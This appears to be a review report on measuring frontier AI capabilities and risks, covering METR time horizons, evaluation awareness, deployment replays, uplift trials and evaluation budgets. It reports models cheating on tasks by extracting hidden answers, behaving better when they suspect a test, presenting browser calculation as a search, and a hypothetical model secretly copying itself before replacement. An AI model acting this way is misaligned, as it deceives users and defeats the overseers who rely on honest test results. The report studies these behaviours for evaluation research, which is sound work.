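The same reanalysis showed that the 80% horizon is ambiguous, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI models. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the Bayesian model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

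An 80% horizon could therefore mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For example, a model that solves an average task 80% of the time might solve an easier one 95% of the time and a harder one 47% of the time, which averages to 74% if there are equal numbers of each. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the two horizons are equal.

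For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one about 0.8 minutes, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported. METR's researchers replied that their method is meant to be closer to the marginal definition, because it fits the curve to every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model, and its marginal 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the 0.8-minute figure came from treating errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. His model used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. If he is right, much of the disagreement comes from not knowing how long the tasks take, and measuring those times would do more to resolve it than building another statistical model.

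### What more tasks bought

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could get credit without solving the problem. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The enlargement greatly reduced the uncertainty for the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. Its estimated 50% horizon had been 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the estimate. With the new tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper bound of about 12 hours, or 2.3 times the estimate. If uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of long tasks, going from 14 to 31 should reduce the factor from 4.4 to about 2.7, so the uncertainty fell slightly more than expected.

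New tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different quantities. It considers the new suite better, but anyone comparing horizons across the two could mistake the effect of changing the tasks for progress.

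Enlarging the suite also did not solve the problem of task lengths. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cost explains much of this. METR told the task contributor that it had spent over $150,000 on timing people for the original study, on top of what it spent acquiring tasks. Getting even the incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. METR's researchers are looking into cheaper methods, such as having AI models estimate how long a task would take a person. Those estimates would still need checking against measured times, especially for tasks longer than any people have been timed completing.

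Using fewer but better tasks isn't an easy alternative. The contributor had also repeated METR's analysis with only the HCAST tasks that METR considered fully private, which left 32 of the original 170. METR calculated that having fewer tasks made the error bars about 2.3 times wider. The smaller set also excluded every task that models older than GPT-4 could solve, so the trend covered about two years instead of six. This made the error bars three times wider again, for a combined factor of about seven. In one version of this analysis, METR's 80% interval for when AI models would reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

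### When models solve nearly everything

By May 2026, the enlarged suite was too easy as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so few were hard enough to show where the model would begin to fail.

A model that passes every task has an ability somewhere above the level of the test. Suppose a model passes six out of six tasks that each take people 8 hours. The zero-failure bound makes a true success rate below 61% on such tasks unlikely, but doesn't rule out any higher rate.

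With a slope of 0.8, a success rate of 61% on 8-hour tasks implies a time horizon of about 14 hours, while a rate of 99% implies about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Both are compatible with the six successes. The likelihood keeps rising as the horizon *h* increases, so the best fit is infinite. If the model had failed one of the six tasks, the best fit would have been about 60 hours. A Bayesian analysis could give a finite answer even with no failures, but its upper limit would come almost entirely from the prior.

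The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the same ceiling in the institute's hacking tasks. The suite had only six tasks of 8 hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit.

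Without a token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. It kept the low limit partly because fitting a curve requires some failures, and partly to keep results comparable between models. The upper error bars for the newest models were still large. AISI's main response was to build harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences.

Harder tasks can become easy before evaluators finish making them. Models had partly mastered MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it. In March 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar tasks that could still measure the best models through the end of the year. By then, AI agents had completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or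 months, such as writing a web browser.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A suite with few informative tasks is also very sensitive to how evaluators treat odd results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

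| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Nobody knows whether the model would have succeeded without the shortcut, so the result that matters is missing, as it is for the stopped runs. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

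METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. Better statistical analysis of the same attempts would not have helped much. To learn what the model can do without cheating, METR would have to fix the tasks or reword the instructions, then run the model again.

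### The suite of November 2026

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure, which suggests that new tasks haven't ended the problem. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

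The longer tasks made the horizon measurable again beyond the old limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is that long, so an analyst using only that suite would have had to extrapolate. However, the lengths of the new tasks are also partly estimates, and the doubts about the old estimates apply to them too.

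AI models looked less capable on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had designed the old suite to consist almost entirely of tasks that a program could mark. Adding more such tasks, or fitting a different curve to the results, can't show how much worse a model does when success depends on judgement.

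## Do corrected test scores predict behaviour and harm outside the test?

An evaluator can correct a score for stopped runs, biased graders and weak elicitation and still misjudge the danger. The model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Even an accurate score is only a proxy for harm, which the evaluator has usually not measured.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

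Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show the model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or real use. Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing. OpenAI looks for a broader category too, which it calls metagaming and defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story.

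A model can process tests differently from real use without mentioning the difference in its output, so researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to tell test prompts from real-use prompts. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, also worked on real-world examples of both kinds of prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal distinction in all six open models it examined, though the models' output mentioned it only some of the time.

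Probes for evaluation awareness can mislead because benchmark questions tend to share a format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the purpose of a prompt from its format and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to the format. A high probe reading may therefore mean only that a prompt looks like a benchmark question.

The reported rate at which a model suspects a test depends heavily on the measure used. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, internal readings suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. The digest also gives figures for individual conversation turns.

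| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written remarks only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model's output alone showed awareness of the test in 1.1% of turns. In the 6.8% of turns with clear internal signs of awareness, the model mentioned the test less than one time in twenty. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found even less written awareness in most of the open models it tested, with almost none in their output.

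Recent reports don't show a consistent trend either. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more than earlier models did. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the model showed more written awareness of being tested than other recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. A rate of evaluation awareness is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured, and it doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

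### Why comparing transcripts is not enough

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can give a misleading estimate of that change, because the two groups may also differ in their scenarios. Suppose an audit has 1,000 runs. Half use crude scenarios, which the model usually recognises as tests but which give it little incentive to misbehave. The other half use realistic scenarios, which it seldom recognises and which give it more incentive.

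| Scenarios | Misbehaviour when the model mentions a test | Misbehaviour when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 8 of 400 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Realistic | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All | 13 of 450 (2.9%) | 47 of 550 (8.5%) |

Awareness has no effect in either kind of scenario, but it appears to cut misbehaviour by two thirds when the two are combined. With other numbers, combining them could hide a real effect.

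Comparing runs of the same scenario would solve the problem in this example, just as adjusting for task length helped with the stopped runs. But runs of the same scenario can still differ in what the model considers doing. Considering something forbidden may lead a model to wonder whether it is being watched, and so to remark on being tested. Runs with such remarks can then look worse than they would if awareness of testing occurred at random.

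The runs without a remark about testing are also a poor comparison group, because in some of them the model is aware of the test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams created a case with a known answer by training models to add type hints, a harmless feature of computer code, more often in test-like settings than in deployment-like ones. They then resampled their main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about testing. The difference in type hints between the two settings was still 7.0%, and in a smaller model it was 65.3%.

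As with the stopped runs, an evaluator who makes no assumption about aware runs can only give a range. If 400 of 1,000 transcripts show internal signs of awareness and the model misbehaves in 6 of the other 600, then the model would have misbehaved in between 0.6% and 40.6% of all 1,000 runs had it been unaware in every one.

### Changing awareness by experiment

To find the causal effect of test awareness, researchers have to change it themselves while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of a model evaluation. The note made almost all the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced their bias.

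The paper concludes that hidden awareness probably did not cause the original bias, because a model that already knew it was in a test would not have reacted to the note. This argument is stronger against full awareness than against a vague suspicion, which the note could have turned into certainty. The note may have worked partly as an instruction to be careful. Telling a model about a test could also have a larger effect than the model's own guess.

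Without a note, activation steering can still change a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, reports that when Anthropic's researchers weakened activations linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that weakening awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and otherwise had limited effects.

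Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test, in which case it will help with misuse more often in real use than it did in the audit. Or the suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also arise in real use, and steering removed a safeguard that normally works. Steering the model on genuine attempts at misuse would help to decide between these explanations, but collecting more ordinary audit transcripts would not.

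Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real will follow. UK AISI can't rule out that awareness affected models' behaviour in its own tests of whether they would undermine safety research.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic detail to an implausible task may do little to disguise the test.

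OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the GPT-5 forecasts discussed earlier reuse real requests, which are plausible by definition. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information, and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. An automatic grader checks the new reply for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations to measure how accurate the forecast was.

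When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. The replayed conversations also closely matched real ones on written awareness and metagaming.

The replays also correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual method, which relies on prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right, about as many as guessing would. Both methods used real users' prompts, so the replays' advantage came mainly from using a representative sample of them.

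The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not fully reproduce the software and tools around the model in ChatGPT. If it had, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An unrealistic set-up can distort a forecast even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

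Agents make this harder, because one run may call hundreds of tools whose responses depend on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools. At first, the simulated runs passed for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. When the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the files and a record of past tool responses, they passed in 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

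Replays also need a record of past use, which outside evaluators seldom have. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. In OpenAI's tests, forecasts from a public dataset were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public forecasts are accurate enough to be useful for common misbehaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and past conversations can't show what people will try once a more capable model lets them.

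### Test scores as surrogate outcomes

Replays work because misbehaviour in a chat is visible in the chat. Other harms happen later and elsewhere, when somebody acts on what the model told them. For these harms, a test of the model's knowledge is a surrogate outcome, measured in place of the harm itself.

The term "surrogate" comes from medicine, where researchers often measure something quick, such as blood pressure, in place of something slow, such as strokes. Surrogates can fail badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which signal a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial of two of the drugs, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

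In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can safely replace the true outcome. His main condition is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

where *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome in the first place. The heart drugs broke the main condition: among patients whose heartbeats were equally regular, those on the drugs could still be in greater danger.

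In an AI evaluation, *T* might be whether a novice completes a dangerous laboratory task, *S* a model's score on a biology benchmark, and *Z* the model that the novice uses. Suppose two models both score 60%, but one answers in experts' shorthand while the other asks what the user can see in the dish and explains the next step. If novices succeed more often with the second model, the score fails Prentice's condition, and estimating the two scores more precisely would not reveal the failure.

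Checking the condition requires studies that measure both the score and the outcome. Medical researchers can measure a surrogate in every patient, so one trial may yield hundreds of pairs of surrogate and outcome. A trial that compares one model with no model yields only one pair, because a benchmark score describes the model rather than each participant.

### Predicting uplift from three studies

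Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making such predictions routinely. They want developers to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what people can do with the tools they already have. They calculate it by dividing people's performance with the system by their performance without it. Because uplift trials take months, they suggest fitting a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores.

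They also list the public results such a regression could use. For one task, reconstructing a virus, Anthropic published ratios for three models: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Suppose, to continue with invented scores, that these models got 40%, 55% and 70% on some benchmark. The best straight line is

uplift ratio = 0.51 + 0.0217 × score

The fit accounts for 91% of the variation and predicts a ratio of 2.35 for a new model that scores 85%, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.0 to 5.7. Negative ratios are impossible, and the upper end is above 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

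The interval is so wide because three studies are used to estimate two unknowns, the line's slope and its height. That leaves one degree of freedom, meaning one independent piece of evidence about how far results scatter around the line. A 95% interval must then extend 12.7 standard errors either way, compared with 2.3 for ten studies. Adding a second benchmark to the formula would make the problem worse, because the formula would then generally fit all three results perfectly and leave no evidence of scatter.

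Even this interval is too optimistic, because it assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the highest score tested. Uplift also depends on the task. For drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, the ratio for Opus 4 was 2.5 rather than 1.82. Pooling both tasks would add data points but require assuming that scores relate to uplift similarly in both.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most of the public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list tested planning or answering questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together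 model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference well within the range expected by chance. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

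The trial recorded nine successes in total, too few to show much about the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they afterwards fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which used partial pooling to combine evidence from all five tasks.

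| Analysis | Success with AI relative to success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planned comparison, core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Bayesian model, core sequence | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Bayesian model, typical new task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The pooled analysis considerably narrowed the interval for the core sequence and moved the estimate from slight harm to slight benefit, without any new participants. A separate analysis of the steps within each task also favoured AI, with AI users having a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. But the pooled estimates for harder tasks rely partly on success at easier ones, and Hong and colleagues chose the model after the trial. Both analyses depend on the trial's data, and both count against a fivefold effect.

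The same AI models had seemed highly capable. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected AI to raise the completion rate for the core sequence from 12% to 27%.

Users probably account for part of the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A benchmark score reflects some of these model errors but almost none of the users' difficulties.

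The trial can't show which benchmark predicts uplift best, because participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also used models from mid-2025, so its estimate may be too low for current models, or for novices with more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

### What standard tests leave out

Tests of conduct have a similar gap between answers and actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In one example, the model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice one email about the replacement among office chat and a fire-safety policy, work out that the email was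 about itself, and think of copying itself without being prompted.

They argue that the answer can predict the action only if behaviour stays the same despite differences in inputs, possible actions, interaction with the surroundings and internal processing. They concede that whether it does is an open empirical question. Gringras found that scaffolds and answer formats can shift safety scores, which gives some reason to doubt that behaviour stays the same, though the finding concerned fairly mild misbehaviour.

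Ordinary products also perform differently from the versions evaluators test. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two benchmarks, covering social bias and safety, to GPT-5.3 Instant. They used both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface that evaluators normally use, with and without web search, and asked each question three times. Search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Without search, the website was less accurate than the programming interface on both benchmarks, but with search it was more accurate on one of them. For up to 21% of questions, the three answers did not all agree.

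Estimating the risk to society requires different numbers from test scores. A risk model typically combines how often someone attempts an attack, the chance of completing each step, and the damage that follows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes an "operationalization gap" between these inputs and what evaluations produce. For example, a benchmark can show that an AI model solves 60% of hacking exercises, but the risk model needs the chance that a criminal group using that AI model gets past defenders who react. There is no agreed formula for converting one number into the other.

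Experts usually fill the gap with their own estimates, which can easily affect the result more than any statistical refinement of the score. If one expert's estimate is twice another's at each of four steps, their estimates for the whole attack differ by a factor of 16.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise most current risk models for treating uncertain quantities as unrelated. Suppose an AI system gives attackers either a 10% or a 90% chance of success at each of four steps, and experts consider the two equally likely. If the system's strength at each step is unrelated to its strength at the others, the average chance of a complete attack is about 6%. It is more realistic to assume that the system is either weak at all four steps or strong at all four, and the average is then about 33%.

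OpenAI can check its forecasts of common misbehaviour a few weeks after a release, but nobody can check risk models of catastrophic attacks that way. Jackson and colleagues note that waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of these models. They think the models may still be useful for comparisons, since two models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most.

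### The case for predicting from scores anyway

One argument for predicting from scores is that the laboratory trial was slow. It ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while participants were still working. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that if developers had to repeat a full trial too often, evaluation could stall and policymakers would be left regulating outdated threats.

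This reply is partly convincing. A developer that releases a model without a new trial is already predicting its uplift from other evidence, and a written formula at least lets others criticise the prediction. But a formula should have to predict well enough to support a decision about a particular model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on a safe task and uplift on the dangerous task it stands in for. At that level, uplift on the safe task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one, which is too little to support such a decision.

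They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. The spot checks are essential because developers who ran trials only after a worrying forecast would discover false alarms but never a model whose benchmark scores understated the danger. Similarly, evaluators who check only the responses a grader flagged never find the violations it missed.

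## How should a limited evaluation budget be divided?

Evaluators can limit spending on expensive human trials by using them only for spot checks. More generally, they can estimate how much error would remain after each possible test and how much that error would matter for their decision.

### Comparing total error

The usual measure of total error is mean squared error, which equals bias² + standard error². Its square root is the typical size of the total error. Suppose the budget allows either a simple test, with many items and plain instructions, or a designed test, with few items and strong elicitation.

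| Test | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 15 points | 1 point | 15.0 points |
| Cheap, four times the data | 15 points | 0.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Designed | 3 points | 6 points | 6.7 points |
| Designed, four times the data | 3 points | 3 points | 4.2 points |

The designed test is much more accurate, although its standard error is six times as large. The two would be equally accurate if the cheap test had a bias of √(45 − 1), or about 6.6 points, so the evaluator only needs to know whether the bias is probably above or below that figure. Larger token budgets added almost nothing to scores on medical questions but about 12 points in mathematics, so a cheap test might be the better choice for medical questions but not for mathematics.

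The designed test's bias of 3 points is also a guess, because nobody knows how much ability the elicitation missed. But the bias would have to be nearly 14 points for the cheap test to be as accurate.

### When a bias does no damage

A bias cancels in a comparison if it is the same for both models. Suppose two models could solve 55% and 65% of the tasks, but weak elicitation lowers both scores by 15 points. They would score 40% and 50%, and the 10-point difference would still be correct.

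Random errors don't cancel this way. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, or 1.4 points for the cheap test and 8.5 for the designed one. Even if the designed test's biases cancel perfectly, the cheap test gives the more accurate comparison unless its own biases differ by more than about 8.4 points.

The models' biases may well differ, since newer models tend to gain more from bigger budgets. Biases also can't be equal when scores are near zero. Two models that could solve 5% and 15% of the tasks might both score 0% on the low-budget test, which would hide the difference between them.

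### Running some items both ways

Evaluators can measure the bias with a paired subsample, a small random set of items that they run under both cheap and strong elicitation. They then combine it with the full set of cheap results:

estimate = average cheap score over all items + average of (strong − cheap) over the paired items

Suppose a model solves 30% of 1,000 items with plain instructions, and the evaluators rerun a random 100 of them with strong elicitation. The model solves 28 of these both ways, 17 only with strong elicitation, 3 only with plain instructions, and 52 not at all. Strong elicitation therefore raises the score on the 100 items by 14 points, and adding this to 30% gives an estimate of 44% for strong elicitation on all 1,000. The standard error is about 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 if the evaluators used the 100 strong runs alone. This method is prediction-powered inference,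 with strong runs in place of human labels.

The evaluators must randomly choose the items to rerun. If they reran only items that the model had failed, 17 of 69 would become successes, and they would overestimate the gap at 25 points. Even with random selection, the estimate would leave out any ability that the strong elicitation also missed.

Evaluators can check whether biases cancel by running the same 100 items both ways on a second model. If its gap is 22 points, the two gaps differ by 8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 6. Using 400 paired items would reduce it to about 3. A small subsample is therefore enough to detect a large difference in bias but not a moderate one.

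### What the evidence costs

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published costs for testing AI agents. Its figures include these:

| Evaluation | What the cost covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent on all the tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
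| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |

Repeating every run on the leaderboard eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. This figure depends on the models and token rates of the time. It covers computing and automatic grading, but not building the tests.

A higher price doesn't guarantee better elicitation. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent solved 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another solved 42% for $171. Evaluators should therefore spend part of their elicitation budget comparing configurations on a few tasks before paying to run one of them on the full set.

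The cost of human work varies even more. If an expert needs 15 minutes to grade a response, 200 reference labels take 50 hours. Timing people on METR's tasks cost over $150,000. The laboratory trial of novices took up to about 24,000 participant-hours, which would cost nearly $480,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. The cost of building new tasks falls somewhere in between, since a good suite can take a small team months to build.

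Expert labels are often the cheapest way to add evidence from designed elicitation. A full uplift trial is hard to justify unless its result could change an important decision.

### Spending less on cheap runs

Evaluators can also spend less on routine testing and move the money elsewhere. With adaptive item choice, which selects the most informative items for each model, some safety benchmarks needed only about ten items. Other researchers cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 on HELM, a large collection of question benchmarks, and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face reports that the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

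The agent method keeps only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70%. This works for ranking, but it is risky for safety evaluation because it drops the tasks that earlier models almost always failed, where a new dangerous ability would first appear. Adaptive item choice also requires items of known difficulty, which new safety tests may not have.

Sequential testing avoids that requirement. Evaluators keep every item available and use the results to decide when to stop. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool for this, which works roughly as follows.

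1. Present the items in random order, so that early results aren't all from easy or hard ones.
2. As results arrive, calculate a 97% interval for the model's success rate on each item and on each group of items.
3. Stop testing an item or group once its interval is narrow enough. The published tests used a width of 5 points.
4. Stop also if the interval has almost ceased to shrink.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, treat the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues for longer and has more chance of finding a rare success.

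In nine test settings with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, averaging 81%. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the shortened evaluations gave scores within 0.6 points of the full ones on average and 2.2 at worst.

Savings were greatest when models did very well or very badly. For independent pass-or-fail runs, a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide takes about 1,900 runs at a success rate of 50%, but only about 360 at 95%.

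These savings may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. The experiments used short questions and writing tasks, not long agent runs, and AISI warns that a test planned with fewer runs will save less. No setting had a success rate below 1%, so the main experiment never used the safeguard for rare successes, which the paper tests separately. The fourth rule can also end a test while the interval is still wide, when more repetitions would add little but new items might help.

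A shortened run also keeps any bias in the full score, so the main benefit comes from using the saved budget to reduce that bias.

### Matching the purchase to the decision

| Decision | Main danger | What to buy first |
|---|---|---|
| Track a trend | Bias that changes over time | Cheap runs, with a paired subsample for each new generation |
| Compare two versions | Bias that differs between them | The same cheap items for both, with a paired subsample |
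| Detect a dangerous ability | Missing a success that was possible | Strong elicitation on the most relevant tasks |
| Rule out a dangerous ability | Mistaking weak elicitation for inability | Strong elicitation, a second team and fine-tuning |

A fair comparison of model versions can use a different prompt for each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that the grading should always be comparable, but that the prompt and settings depend on the question. A company choosing a model for its existing product should use the same prompt and settings for both, while an evaluator comparing two models' capabilities should find good settings for each.

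One convincing success can be enough to detect an ability. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, and a reviewer confirms that it used no unintended shortcut, it has the ability even if its average score is low. A model that succeeds in one attempt in 20 on average has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. The evaluators can stop once they confirm a success, unless they also need to know how reliable the ability is.

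Sixty failures are much less informative. They put an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate with that prompt, scaffold and token limit. Ruling out the ability also requires evidence that better elicitation wouldn't have helped.

This difference creates a problem for testing in stages. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described a pilot with three tiers. Automated tests took a few days, tests with elicitation designed for the specific model took one to two weeks, and the deepest investigations, which could include expert red-teaming and human uplift studies, took several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggered testing in the next.

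A tiered system saves money when the early tests flag most dangers. But a model whose dangerous ability they miss never reaches the later tiers. AISI recognised this, and its list of open questions includes when lower tiers produce false negatives. Sending a random sample of the models with reassuring results to the next tier as well would start to answer that question.

### Would the result change the decision?

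The French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Decision theorists formalize this idea as the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best decision without a test minus the expected loss from the best decision with it.

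Suppose a developer can release a model normally or add strict safeguards, which would cost $5 million in delays and lost customers. Releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards would cause an expected $50 million in harm. The cheap test detects 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The designed test detects 90% and wrongly flags 10%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Test | Expected cost of the best decision | Value of the test |
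|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $5.00 million | – |
| 20% | Cheap | $5.00 million | $0 |
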